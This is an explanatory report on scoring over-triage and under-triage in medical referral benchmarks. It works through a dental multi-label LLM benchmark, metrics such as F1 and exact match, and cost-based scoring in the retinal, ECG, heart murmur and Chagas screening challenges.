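The average also depends on the mix of patients. Half of the benchmark's cases are emergencies, a far higher share than a health centre would see. Suppose 5% of patients were emergencies, 25% needed referral that day and 70% could stay. Under the main costs, Llama 3.1 8B would then average about 1.0 point per patient, Llama 70B 0.9 to 1.2 and Claude 0.8 to 1.5. The model that downgraded 77% of emergencies would score about as well as the two that downgraded none.

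## Dental referral: when one patient needs several referrals

Dental patients often need referrals to several departments, so a system can miss one referral and also add one the patient doesn't need. A system that assigns each patient a single urgency level can make only one error per patient. He and colleagues built their benchmark from the records of 246 patients at a university dental hospital. Each case has the patient's complaint and a panoramic X-ray of the jaws. Two senior dentists independently chose the treatments each patient needed from 22 labels, then settled their disagreements by discussion and wrote down their reasons.

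The labels belong to eight departments: periodontology (gum disease), cariology (fillings and discoloured teeth), endodontics (root canals), crowns, bridges, dentures, implants, and oral surgery. Patients needed 2.6 departments on average, and 79% needed at least two. Within a department, the labels mostly separate simpler from harder work. For example, a junior dentist can treat the root canal of a front tooth in a standard appointment, while a molar usually needs a more experienced dentist, a microscope and more time.

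Nineteen models and three junior dentists received the same instructions and answered yes or no to all 22 labels.

### Both errors in one patient

One patient reported gum disease and broken teeth on the upper left. The senior dentists assigned two labels, complex gum treatment and extraction. Gemini 3 Pro assigned three: complex gum treatment, molar root canal and back-tooth crowns.

| Finding | Senior dentists | Gemini 3 Pro |
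|---|---|---|
| Widespread bone loss | Complex gum treatment | Complex gum treatment |
| Lower left first molar | Bone loss between the roots, part of the gum treatment | Infection at the root tip, so a root canal |
| Upper left second molar | Broken down to a root, so extraction | Heavily restored, so a crown |
| Lower right wisdom tooth | Tilted, with bone loss beside it, so extraction | Impacted, but no referral |

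The model made one correct referral, omitted one (extraction) and added two that the patient did not need (root canal and crowns), so it both over-triaged and under-triaged the patient. Anyone who compared only the number of referrals would see three where two were needed and conclude that the model had been too cautious.

The model made two of the errors by sending the broken molar to the crown department instead of oral surgery. A referral to the wrong department always creates both an omission and an unneeded referral. Here, the root stays in the jaw, and the patient attends an appointment about crowning a tooth that the senior dentists wanted to remove.

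The extraction label can also undercount missed referrals, because it is a single yes-or-no label for the whole mouth. The model failed to refer two teeth for extraction, but this counts as one omission. If it had referred the wisdom tooth and still planned to crown the broken molar, the label would have been correct and the score would have shown no omission.

Merging the 22 labels into eight departments can hide even more. The referral rules written by the hospital's dentists send every impacted wisdom tooth to minor oral surgery, which involves cutting the gum or removing bone. The senior dentists chose simple extraction for this patient's wisdom tooth. Gemini 3 Pro described the tooth as impacted, so under those rules it should have chosen minor surgery. Scored on the 22 labels, that choice would still have left one omission (extraction) and added an unneeded referral (minor surgery).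 Scoring by department would have shown neither error, because both treatments belong to oral surgery.

Those hidden errors matter if the software books the treatment itself, because the patient could arrive for a short extraction appointment but need an operation. They don't matter if a surgeon examines the patient before booking the treatment, since the referral then only has to reach the right department.

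### Scoring a set of referrals

All the usual scores for multi-label output come from three counts: correct referrals (c), omissions (o) and unneeded referrals (u).

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Patients with o = 0 and u = 0, divided by all patients | How often is the whole list right? |
| Hamming loss | (o + u) / number of yes-or-no answers | What share of the answers are wrong? |
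| Precision | c / (c + u) | What share of the named referrals did patients need? |
| Recall | c / (c + o) | What share of the needed referrals did the system name? |
| F1 | 2c / (2c + o + u) | The harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| F2 | 5c / (5c + 4o + u) | A version of F1 that gives recall more weight |

Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision for positive predictive value, so F1 combines the same two denominators that trauma researchers often mix.

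Suppose a patient needs periodontology, oral surgery and dentures, and three models choose from the eight departments. Model A selects only periodontology. Model B selects all three needed departments, plus endodontics and crowns. Model C selects periodontology, oral surgery and endodontics. The last two rows of the table show the total penalty when one kind of error counts five times as much as the other.

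| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Omissions | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unneeded referrals | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact match | No | No | No |
| Hamming loss | 2/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| F2 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Cost, omission 5 and unneeded 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost, omission 1 and unneeded 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

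Exact match and Hamming loss give the three models the same score. F1 ranks B first because it rises with the number of correct referrals when the number of errors is fixed. F1 would still rank B first in a clinic so short of appointments that an unneeded referral did five times as much harm as an omission, even though B would then do the most harm of the three.

F1 has a built-in weighting of missed referrals against unnecessary ones, although it is often described as a neutral balance of the two. F1 equals twice the number of correct referrals divided by the sum of the number named and the number needed. Adding a referral that the patient needs with probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it tends to raise the score when p is greater than half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.4 therefore gains by naming any referral with a probability above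 20%, which amounts to treating a missed referral as 4 times as bad as an unnecessary one. At an F1 of 0.8, the threshold is 40% and a missed referral counts as 1.5 times as bad. The weighting changes with the system's accuracy, even though the harm to patients from each error stays the same.

Hamming loss favours systems that make few referrals, because most patients do not need most departments. Across the eight departments, a system that never referred anyone would get about 68% of its answers right. Exact match is harsh because every label must be correct. If a system answered each label correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get the whole list right for only 10% of patients when there are 22 labels, and 43% when there are eight.

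Evaluators also have to decide how to average across labels. Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all labels and then calculates one score, so common labels dominate. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each label and then averages the scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 0.91 for oral surgery and 0.72 for dentures, but 0.24 for implants and 0.22 for bridges. Its macro-F1 over the eight departments was 0.49 and its micro-F1 was 0.66. Neither average weights errors by how much harm they do.

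### Nineteen models and three junior dentists

The next table gives the average for the three dentists, the four proprietary models with the highest macro-F1 on the 22 labels, the best open general-purpose model (Ministral 3 14B) and the best medical model (MedGemma 27B).

| | Micro-F1, 22 labels | Macro-F1, 22 labels | Exact match, 22 labels | Micro-F1, 8 departments | Exact match, 8 departments |
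|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Junior dentists** | 0.53 | 0.40 | 8.3% | 0.73 | 27.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.46 | 0.30 | 4.9% | 0.66 | 22.0% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0.45 | 0.29 | 11.8% | 0.64 | 22.4% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.40 | 0.27 | 4.1% | 0.58 | 21.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.35 | 0.27 | 2.4% | 0.57 | 13.0% |
| **Ministral 3 14B** | 0.25 | 0.19 | 2.9% | 0.45 | 16.3% |
| **MedGemma 27B** | 0.17 | 0.12 | 2.9% | 0.36 | 13.0% |

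Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 beat the dentists' average on exact match across the 22 labels, although He and colleagues write that the dentists' lead holds on all four of their measures. Gemini 3 Pro got the whole list right for 29 patients and Grok 4 for 23, while the dentists averaged 20. The individual dentists scored 12, 19 and 30, so Gemini 3 Pro was within their range.

Exact match also ranked the dentists in the opposite order to macro-recall. The dentist with the highest macro-recall (0.44) had the fewest perfect lists, and the one with the lowest (0.41) had the most. A clinician who adds a referral when in doubt will find more of what patients need but will also spoil more otherwise perfect lists. A hospital that chose a system by exact match could therefore get one that omits more needed treatments.

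As a baseline, sending every patient to all eight departments would give a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.33 and a micro-F1 of 0.49. All 12 open and medical models had a lower micro-F1 than this, and all seven proprietary models had a higher one.

Merging the treatment labels into departments raised the number of patients Gemini 3 Flash got exactly right from 12 to 54. For the 42 additional patients, 17% of the total, the model had made errors in choosing treatments but still chosen exactly the right departments. He and colleagues conclude that routing patients to departments is a more realistic use of these models than choosing treatments, although the dentists were better at both.

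The dentists may have had an advantage over the models because the prompt listed the labels but left out the hospital's referral rules, such as the one requiring a crown after a root canal on a back tooth. A dentist is likely to know such conventions from training. All the cases came from one hospital, and the models date from 2024 to early 2026.

### More needs, more omissions

The models did worse relative to the dentists as the number of departments a patient needed increased. For patients who needed one department, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the dentists, with an F1 of 0.59 against 0.55. For patients who needed five or more, its F1 was 0.36, while the dentists scored 0.57. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.28 between the same two groups.

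A system that names about the same number of referrals for every patient will show this kind of decline. If it named only one department each time, always a correct one, its F1 would be 1.00 for patients with one need, 0.50 for those with three and 0.33 for those with five. The models' lists were too short. About half of the patients needed more than two departments, but most models named more than two far less often. The dentists' lists were close to the right length.

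As a second check, the published macro-recall was below the macro-F1 for 17 of the 19 models, all except Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For any label, F1 lies between precision and recall, so this means that recall tends to be lower than precision for those 17 models. For the dentists, recall was higher than precision.

Most of the omissions seem to stem from mistakes with the X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a judge, compared six models' explanations with those of senior dentists and sorted the failures into five types. The most common by far was leaving out an important X-ray finding, followed by misreading one. Ignoring the patient's complaint was rare. A senior dentist who checked 60 of the outputs agreed with 95% of the judge's ratings. The models still needed both the X-ray and the complaint. For a patient with bleeding gums and milk teeth that had never fallen out, a Gemini model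 given only the complaint missed the need for surgery on four impacted wisdom teeth. When given only the X-ray, it missed the gum disease.

He and colleagues then plotted omission risk against over-referral burden. The dentists had a much lower omission risk than the models and a slightly higher over-referral burden. They conclude from this that the models miss needed referrals without a clear gain in efficiency. But they give no formula for either axis, and the conclusion about efficiency depends on which formulas they used.

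Suppose each patient needs three departments. A dentist names four, of which 30% are unneeded, and a model names two, of which 25% are unneeded. If over-referral is measured per decision, as the share of named referrals that are unneeded, the two look almost equal. But the dentist makes 1.2 unneeded referrals per patient and the model makes 0.5. The model therefore makes 0.7 fewer unneeded referrals per patient, but misses 1.3 more needed ones. If the axis instead shows unneeded referrals per patient, a small difference on the plot would mean that the models had avoided very few unneeded referrals.

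Under either definition, the dentist's approach is better unless an unneeded referral is nearly twice as bad as an omission (1.3/0.7). The finding that the models omit too many referrals is therefore well supported, but the claim that they gain almost nothing in return is less certain.

Omissions also dominate in broader tests of medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission and harm from commission (doing something wrong) separately, and all six models scored higher on omission harm. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large had almost the same average commission harm, 0.60 and 0.61, but their omission harm was 2.28 and 0.86. A single combined score would not have shown that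 the difference between the two models was in omission harm.

Part of this imbalance comes from how the evaluators scored the answers. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient, which leaves out much of the damage from over-triage, such as cost and longer queues. Their automated grader also tended to count an action as omitted when the model had only implied it.

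### A four-way count of patients

Evaluators can place each patient in one of four groups: no errors, omissions only, unneeded referrals only, or both. This shows whether the two errors affect the same patients, which averages over labels do not.

| | No unneeded referral | At least one unneeded referral |
|---|---|---|
| **No omission** | Complete | Unneeded only |
| **At least one omission** | Omission only | Both |

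In the invented example, model A's patient belongs in "omission only", model B's in "unneeded only" and model C's in "both". The real patient whom Gemini 3 Pro referred for a crown also belongs in "both".

In a hypothetical example, two systems each refer 100 patients, and every patient needs two referrals. The first system gives 60 patients exactly the referrals they need. For each of the other 40, it omits one needed referral and adds one unneeded referral. The second gives 20 patients exactly the referrals they need, omits one needed referral for each of 40 others, and adds one unneeded referral for each of the last 40. Both systems make 160 correct referrals, 40 omissions and 40 unneeded referrals, so their Hamming loss, precision, recall and micro-F1 are the same.

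The two systems need different fixes. The first probably confuses one department with another, so a developer should look at which pairs it swaps. The second misses some problems and refers others unnecessarily. Exact match would distinguish these two systems (60% against 20%), but not a system with 40 patients in "omission only" from one with 40 in "unneeded only".

The closest precedent is *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026). Its graders decide whether an answer could harm the patient, then record the type and severity of the harm. Flagging only harmful answers excludes small errors, which is sensible for judging safety but would leave many needless referrals uncounted.

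The four-way count uses the same answers as exact match, so it needs no new data. But it treats a patient with one omission the same as a patient with four, so the evaluator should also report the average number of omissions and unneeded referrals per patient. For a hierarchy like the dental one, counting both by treatment and by department is useful because the difference shows how many patients reached the right department with the wrong treatment plan.

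### A weight for each label

The dental labels differ widely in importance. One covers veneers and bleaching for discoloured teeth. Another, a general consultation in oral surgery, covers tumours, cysts, fractures and diseases of the lining of the mouth. Macro-F1 gives the two equal weight, and so does a score that penalises every missed referral by the same amount.

A more realistic score gives each label its own pair of weights:

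Cost = sum over all labels of (omission weight × omissions + unneeded weight × unneeded referrals)

Suppose a missed referral adds 8 penalty points for surgery, 4 for periodontology and 2 for dentures, and every unneeded referral adds 1. In the invented example, model A's penalty is still 10 and model B's is still 2, but model C's falls from 6 to 3 because the referral it missed was the least serious. If C had missed the surgery referral instead of the denture referral, its penalty would have been 9, but its Hamming loss, F1 and F2 would have been the same.

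The weights also give each label its own referral threshold. If a missed referral is weighted 49 times as heavily as an unnecessary one for a possible tumour, and equally for veneers, the thresholds are 2% and 50%, so no single cut-off would suit all 22 labels.

Weights that differ by label may still be too crude, because the same treatment can be urgent for one patient and optional for another. Wu and colleagues set weights case by case. Three physicians rated every management option in each case, 4,249 in total, from 1 to 9. A doctor should recommend options rated 7 to 9, so omitting one is an error. Recommending an option rated 1 to 3 is also an error. Ratings of 1 and 9 indicate severe harm, but only when all three physicians agree. Options rated 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no harm rating. In a simplified example about an ordinary urinary infection, sending the patient to an emergency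 department is one of the harmful options.

This method takes a lot of specialists' time. A dental hospital could compromise by setting one pair of weights per label and letting the senior dentists adjust them for unusual patients. They should do so before they see any model's answers, since weights chosen afterwards could favour a particular system.

### When costs do not add up

Adding up the harm from each error assumes that this harm doesn't depend on the patient's other referrals. In dental care, it does depend on them, in several ways.

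Some treatments are substitutes for one another. The hospital's rules require a dentist who extracts a tooth other than a wisdom tooth to consider replacing it with a bridge, a denture or an implant. If the reference standard lists a denture and the model suggests an implant, the model is scored as having missed one referral and made an unneeded one, even if the patient could reasonably have had either. The rules also sometimes allow two answers. A patient with an impacted lower wisdom tooth and an ordinary upper one can be referred for minor surgery alone or for both minor surgery and extraction, but under exact match, only the answer the senior dentists wrote down counts as correct.

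Other referrals are needed together. Because a root canal on a back tooth requires a crown, a model that overlooks an infected molar misses two referrals through one mistake, and a model that wrongly detects an infection makes two unneeded referrals. The total number of referral errors then exaggerates the difference between a system that makes such a mistake and one that overlooks the need for a simple filling.

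Errors can also make each other worse. If a system refers a patient for a crown on a tooth that needs extraction, the unnecessary crown referral and the missed extraction referral do more harm together than they would separately, since the patient may pay for the crown and then lose the tooth. Dentures often have to wait until a surgeon has removed the remaining bad teeth, so a correct denture referral may achieve little if the surgical referral is missing.

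A correct referral can make an omission less harmful. The patient with the broken molar was still going to see a gum specialist, who might well notice the root and arrange an extraction, whereas a patient whose only referral is missing may see nobody. Both omissions have the same weight. For the same reason, simply adding the weights can penalize wrong-department errors too heavily. If an omission has a weight of 5 and an unneeded referral has a weight of 1, sending a patient to the wrong department adds 6 to the penalty and sending them nowhere adds 5, even though a dentist in the wrong department can at least redirect the patient.

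Scoring by clinical problem instead of by label would fix the first two problems. The evaluator lists the acceptable referrals for each clinical problem, counts any of them as correct, and treats linked treatments as one item. Wu and colleagues let their experts mark options as equivalent, dependent on one another, or contraindicated together, though they acknowledge that their scoring simplifies the connections in real care. Fixing the other problems requires a penalty for the whole plan. Setting one for every combination of 22 labels would be impractical, but clinicians could set penalties for the few combinations they consider most dangerous, such as a crown without the necessary extraction, and add up the individual penalties for the rest.

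### One grade per case: TeleMedBench and CPGPrompt

Two other benchmarks reduce each patient's referral to a single grade or destination. In *TeleMedBench*, a judge language model reads the doctor model's final plan and records the urgency of the referral (emergency, soon or routine) and how well the department fits. A department outside the reference standard can still count as a match if it suits the patient's condition and can do what is needed. A fixed table converts urgency and department fit into one grade: accurate, acceptable or unacceptable. A clear safety risk makes the grade unacceptable regardless of urgency or department fit.

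This scoring is more forgiving of reasonable substitutes than the dental scoring, and the judge assesses destination and timing separately. But the final grade combines the two, so the pass rates, which range from 74% to 93% across models, do not show whether the errors were over-triage or under-triage. The rates also cover only the 124 of 579 public cases in which the patient needed a new referral. In the other 455, an added referral fails only if it is substantively wrong, and it does not count toward the referral pass rate. A model that referred almost everyone could therefore score well.

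*CPGPrompt* does measure unneeded referrals, but on few patients. Its headache test has 98 vignettes that require referral and 30 that do not. The system referred all 98 with a precision of 0.82, which means it also referred 21 or 22 of the 30. Its over-triage rate by need was therefore 70% or 73%, despite an F1 of 0.90. The back pain test has no patients who can do without a referral, so its perfect precision was guaranteed, and the prostate cancer test has only five such patients.

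In the second part of the test, the system must choose the correct pathway, and its macro-F1 for headache was 0.44. Each vignette has only one right answer, unlike the dental cases. When a patient meets several criteria, only the most urgent action is used as the reference standard. A patient who needs an emergency department today and a neurologist next month would therefore count as correctly referred even if the system arranged only the emergency visit.

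## Heart and eye screening: scores built from clinical costs

By 2018, years before the language-model benchmarks described above, designers of heart and eye screening systems were scoring errors by their consequences. Some scores gave each kind of error a fixed penalty. Later scores made each referral more expensive as a system referred more patients, or fixed the number of patients a clinic could test.

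### Penalty points at Moorfields Eye Hospital

DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes its four referral levels: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. The urgent level is for abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina, which can destroy sight quickly. The semi-urgent level is for fluid in the retina, often from diabetes.

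The researchers tested the system on 997 patients, using later medical records to decide which referral level each had needed. It was wrong for 55 of them (5.5%). The two best of eight human experts, looking at the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. The system never sent an urgent patient to observation only.

The team also assigned penalty points to each wrong decision. For patients who needed urgent referral, the points roughly equal the weeks of treatment time they might lose. The maximum, 100, is for an urgent patient sent to observation only, whom the hospital would not call back. The team set the other penalties relative to these, reasoning that over-triage harms an individual less than under-triage does. The system had a lower average penalty than any of the eight experts.

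The study's clinical experts chose the points, which De Fauw and colleagues call an initial estimate. All six authors credited with clinical expertise worked for DeepMind or were its paid contractors, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with points chosen by an outside group.

The system also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had tuned it to the penalty table and made no such adjustment to the experts' decisions. The system produces a probability for each level, and the researchers multiplied each probability by a factor before picking the highest. For example, if a scan has a 30% chance of being urgent and a 70% chance of being routine, tripling the urgent figure gives 90 against 70, and the patient gets an urgent referral. In one version they chose the factors to balance accuracy against penalty points, and in another to minimise the points alone.

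The table includes harm to the individual patient but not the effect of over-triage on other patients. *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis* cites an audit at an eye clinic in Southampton, where 74.2% of referrals had no treatable form of age-related macular degeneration, the disease that most often causes these abnormal vessels. Assessing those patients reduced the clinic's ability to care for the others.

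A later study, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), tested the Moorfields system on scans from high-street optometrists and reported a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of only 20.0% for the decision to refer. It also scored the same decisions against the system's own preset referral rules. The counts below follow from the study's percentages and confidence intervals.

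| 204 patients | Clinical reference standard | System's own referral rules |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, needed it | 163 | 191 |
| Referred, did not need it | 28 | 0 |
| Not referred, needed it | 6 | 4 |
| Not referred, did not need it | 7 | 9 |

Over-triage by need was 80% (28 of 35) when judged by the clinical standard and zero when judged by the system's rules. The human assessors who set the clinical standard also considered the patient's history and preferences, while the system saw only the scan. Among patients who did need a referral, the system chose the wrong urgency for 14.8%, compared with 2.8% for human assessors. The system could not process 30% of the images because of their size or format. A penalty table cannot correct for problems like these because it only weights the errors that a particular test and reference standard reveal.

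*Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) converts a table of clinical costs into penalties that a model learns from during training, and also rewards correct answers. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) takes its costs from American billing codes instead of expert judgement. Following up suspected abnormal vessels costs $343.91 for an eye examination, a photograph and a scan of the blood vessels, while a normal retina needs only the $149.64 examination. These prices are easier to check than penalty points, but they measure the cost of tests, not of lost sight. Following up diabetic swelling of the retina also costs $343.91, although Moorfields treats it as less urgent than abnormal vessels.

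### Partial credit: the 2020 and 2021 ECG challenges

PhysioNet runs an annual competition in which teams write software for a medical problem. In 2020 and 2021 the task was to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and list every diagnosis that applied. The 2020 competition had 43,101 training recordings and scored 27 diagnoses. The organisers designed a new score because, as *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* explains, "not all misdiagnosed classifications are equally bad". Under this score, a system earns partial credit when it confuses two diagnoses that lead to similar treatment.

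*MedTric*, a 2023 paper on scoring multi-label diagnosis, sets out the formula. Every pairing of a true diagnosis with a named one has a weight, which is 1 for a correct match and usually less for a mismatch. For each patient:

Credit = sum of the weights for all pairings / number of different diagnoses in the two lists combined

The organisers add up the credit for all patients and rescale the total:

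Score = (system's credit − credit for always answering "normal") / (credit for perfect answers − credit for always answering "normal")

A perfect system scores 1, one that calls every ECG normal scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm with similar treatment, so let naming flutter have an invented weight of 0.5, and let "normal" have a weight of 0.2. If this patient were the whole test, the scores would be:

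| Answer | Sum of weights | Diagnoses in the two lists | Credit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrillation | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fibrillation and flutter | 1 + 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Flutter | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Normal | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |

Flutter earns 0.25 credit, not 0.5, because the answer omits one diagnosis and adds an unneeded one, which makes the combined list longer. The score also rewards hedging. If a system assigns equal probability to the two rhythms, naming one scores 0.58 on average, while naming both scores 0.72. Hedging is harmless when the treatments are similar, but it would encourage over-triage if each diagnosis triggered its own referral.

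Partial credit could solve one problem in dental scoring, where an implant may be a reasonable substitute for a denture. However, somebody has to set a weight for each pair of labels, and *MedTric* points out that using the ECG score on other data requires new medical knowledge. As with weighted kappa, the weights must also depend on the direction of the error, or the score will treat under-triage and over-triage alike.

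Rescaling makes a score easier to interpret but also makes it depend on the data set, because always answering "normal" earns more credit when more of the patients are healthy. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods* reports scores of 0.426 on the validation data and 0.298 on the full test, so its final system achieved about 30% of the possible improvement over calling every ECG normal. The system still placed 12th of 41. Researchers continued to use the score after the competition, and *ECG-Mamba*, from 2025, reports it alongside two standard measures of how well a model ranks patients.

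### Rising costs: the 2022 heart murmur challenge

The 2022 competition used recordings of heart sounds, mostly from children in rural Brazil. In one of its two tasks, software decided which patients to refer to an expert, who would confirm or rule out abnormal heart function. Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues (2023), in *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings*, give the total cost as the sum of four parts:

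Total cost = 10n + n × g(x) + 10,000 × TP + 50,000 × FN

Here n is the number of patients, and running the algorithm costs 10 for each. TP is the number of ill patients whom the system refers, each of whom needs treatment costing 10,000. FN is the number of ill patients it misses, each of whom costs 50,000 in late or missed treatment. The remaining part, g(x), is the cost of expert screening per patient in the whole group, and depends on x, the share of patients referred:

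g(x) = 25 + 397x − 1,718x² + 11,296x⁴

The organisers chose these numbers so that each screening would be cheapest when the system referred 25% of patients. Experts and equipment sit idle if it refers fewer, while referring more exceeds the clinic's capacity and raises costs steeply.

Under the formula, the referral threshold depends on demand. Referring an ill patient replaces a cost of 50,000 with one of 10,000, saving 40,000. Referral is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of illness exceeds the cost of one more screening divided by 40,000.

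| Share referred | Average cost per screening | Cost of one more screening | Referral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 244 | 244 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 4,327 | 11% |
| 75% | 3,907 | 16,882 | 42% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 42,145 | above 100% |

By the cost ratio from the earlier section, a missed case is about 163 times as bad as an unneeded referral when the clinic is at its ideal capacity, 8 times when the system refers half of patients, and 1.4 times when it refers three-quarters. In the last row, another referral would not be worth its cost even for someone who was certainly ill. That is hard to defend clinically, although it happens only when a system refers more than about 98% of patients.

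### How cost and accuracy ranked the teams

CUED_Acoustics had the lowest cost of the 39 ranked teams, and Leicester Fox had the highest accuracy. The counts in the next table reproduce each team's published accuracy, F-measure and cost on the 477 test cases, 242 of which had abnormal heart function. Costs are per patient.

| | CUED_Acoustics | Leicester Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients referred | 225 of 242 | 142 of 242 |
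| Healthy patients referred | 173 of 235 | 81 of 235 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Cost of algorithm | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of expert screening | 4,635 | 375 |
| Cost of treatment | 4,717 | 2,977 |
| Cost of missed disease | 1,782 | 10,482 |
| **Total cost** | **11,144** | **13,844** |

Leicester Fox ranked 26th by cost because it missed 100 ill patients, while CUED_Acoustics missed 17. By need, Leicester Fox had 41% under-triage and 34% over-triage, while CUED_Acoustics had 7% under-triage and 74% over-triage. The five most accurate teams ranked 26th, 1st, 29th, 25th and 2nd by cost, so a hospital that chose by accuracy could easily have picked a system that missed many ill children.

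By comparison, referring everyone would cost 15,083 per patient, referring no one about 25,400, and a perfect system about 5,600. Six of the ranked teams had higher costs than referring everyone, and two had exactly the same cost and accuracy as that policy. Reyna and colleagues attribute the generally poor results to the difficulty of judging heart function from sound alone.

The competition's other task, detecting murmurs, used fixed weights. A correct answer earned 5 points for a patient with a murmur, 3 for a patient whose recording the expert found unclear, and 1 for a patient without a murmur. The score was the points earned divided by the points available. Two teams scored 0.525 with an accuracy of 20.8%, which is what a system would get by reporting a murmur in every patient. A third team got the same score with an accuracy of 77.8%. The weights gave so much credit for finding murmurs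 that a system could report one in every patient and still tie with a system that was usually right.

Reyna and colleagues acknowledge that cost-based scoring is controversial because healthcare costs are a poor proxy for health needs. They also say that anyone using the formula elsewhere should adapt it to local disease rates and resources. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* reworks one competition entry for low-income settings and examines which patients it underdiagnoses.

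### Fixed capacity: the 2025 Chagas challenge

Chagas disease is a parasitic infection, common in Latin America, that can damage the heart years later. A blood test confirms it, but many affected areas cannot test everyone. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which software gave each ECG a risk score to help choose whom to test first. The organisers estimated that much of Brazil had the capacity to test 5% of people, so they measured the share of all true cases that fell in the top 5% of scores.

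If p is the share of people with the disease and m is the share whom the clinic can test, a system must satisfy:

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × over-triage by need ≤ m

The competition used p = 2% and m = 5%. In a group of 10,000 people, that means 200 cases and 500 tests. A system that finds 60 cases makes 440 unneeded referrals and misses 140 people. Each additional case found reduces both numbers by one, so the organisers did not have to decide how much worse a missed case is than an unneeded referral.

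The score requires a system to rank people, not just give each one a yes or no. Suppose a system flags 1,000 of the 10,000 people with equal confidence, including 100 of the 200 cases. Only 500 people can be tested, and the organisers break ties at random, so the system finds 50 cases on average and scores 0.25. Testing 500 of the 10,000 people at random would find 10 cases on average and score 0.05.

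Three sets of ECGs, all with blood-test results, made up the final test. The top three teams scored as follows:

| Team | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| DlaskaLabMUI | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 | 0.283 |
| AIChagas | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.129 | 0.280 |

The winner therefore missed about two-thirds of cases on average and seven in eight in ELSA-Brasil. More people in that group had no symptoms, and Reyna and colleagues consider it the closest match to a national screening campaign. ELSA-Brasil has about 280 cases, so the three teams found about 35, 33 and 36 of them. Each team found more than twice the 14 that random testing would find, but differences this small are weak evidence of which system is best.

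The scores on the other two sets may be less reliable. About half of the original REDS-II test recordings came from people with the disease, so the organisers reduced the share to 2% by adding slightly altered copies of ECGs from people without it. This increased the number of recordings from 560 to 13,720, with each ECG from an uninfected person appearing about 48 times. If the copies get similar risk scores, 15 of these people could fill all 686 places in the top 5%, and the result would depend on so few people even though the data set looks large.

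The training data had weaker labels. Most came from patients' own reports, and the organisers assumed that a group of Europeans did not have the disease. Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026), in *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms*, tried to work around the weak labels by first training their model to predict blood test results from ECGs. Their model scored 0.269 and placed fifth.

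### When each rule misleads

The next table applies four rules to the same decisions from the two heart murmur teams to show how much the choice of rule matters. The fixed penalties are 5 points for a missed case and 1 for an unneeded referral. The last row assumes the clinic has only 119 expert appointments, enough for 25% of patients, and fills them at random from those each system refers.

| Rule | CUED_Acoustics | Leicester Fox | Better system |
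|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 62.1% | Leicester Fox |
| Fixed penalties, total points | 258 | 581 | CUED_Acoustics |
| Rising cost, per patient | 11,144 | 13,844 | CUED_Acoustics |
| Fixed capacity, ill patients found | 67 | 76 | Leicester Fox |

When appointments are scarce, Leicester Fox does better because 64% of the patients it refers are ill, compared with 57% for CUED_Acoustics. A clinic could use the systems' probabilities instead of choosing patients at random. This might change the result, since CUED_Acoustics ranked patients slightly better overall.

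Fixed penalties ignore crowding, so they work best when a clinic has spare appointments or the system handles a small share of its patients. In this comparison the exact penalties hardly matter, since CUED_Acoustics is better whenever a missed case is more than 1.1 times as bad as an unneeded referral.

A rising referral cost accounts for crowding but needs more assumptions, which can affect the ranking. If each missed case cost less than about 34,500 instead of 50,000, Leicester Fox would have the lower total. The share of ill patients matters even more. Half of the test patients had abnormal heart function. If only 10% did, and both systems kept the same error rates for ill and healthy patients, CUED_Acoustics would cost about 4,320 per patient and Leicester Fox about 2,810. CUED_Acoustics would still refer three-quarters of the patients, most of them healthy, and those referrals would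 be very expensive because they would fall on the steep part of the cost curve. A hospital should recalculate the cost with its own share of ill patients before relying on the competition's ranking.

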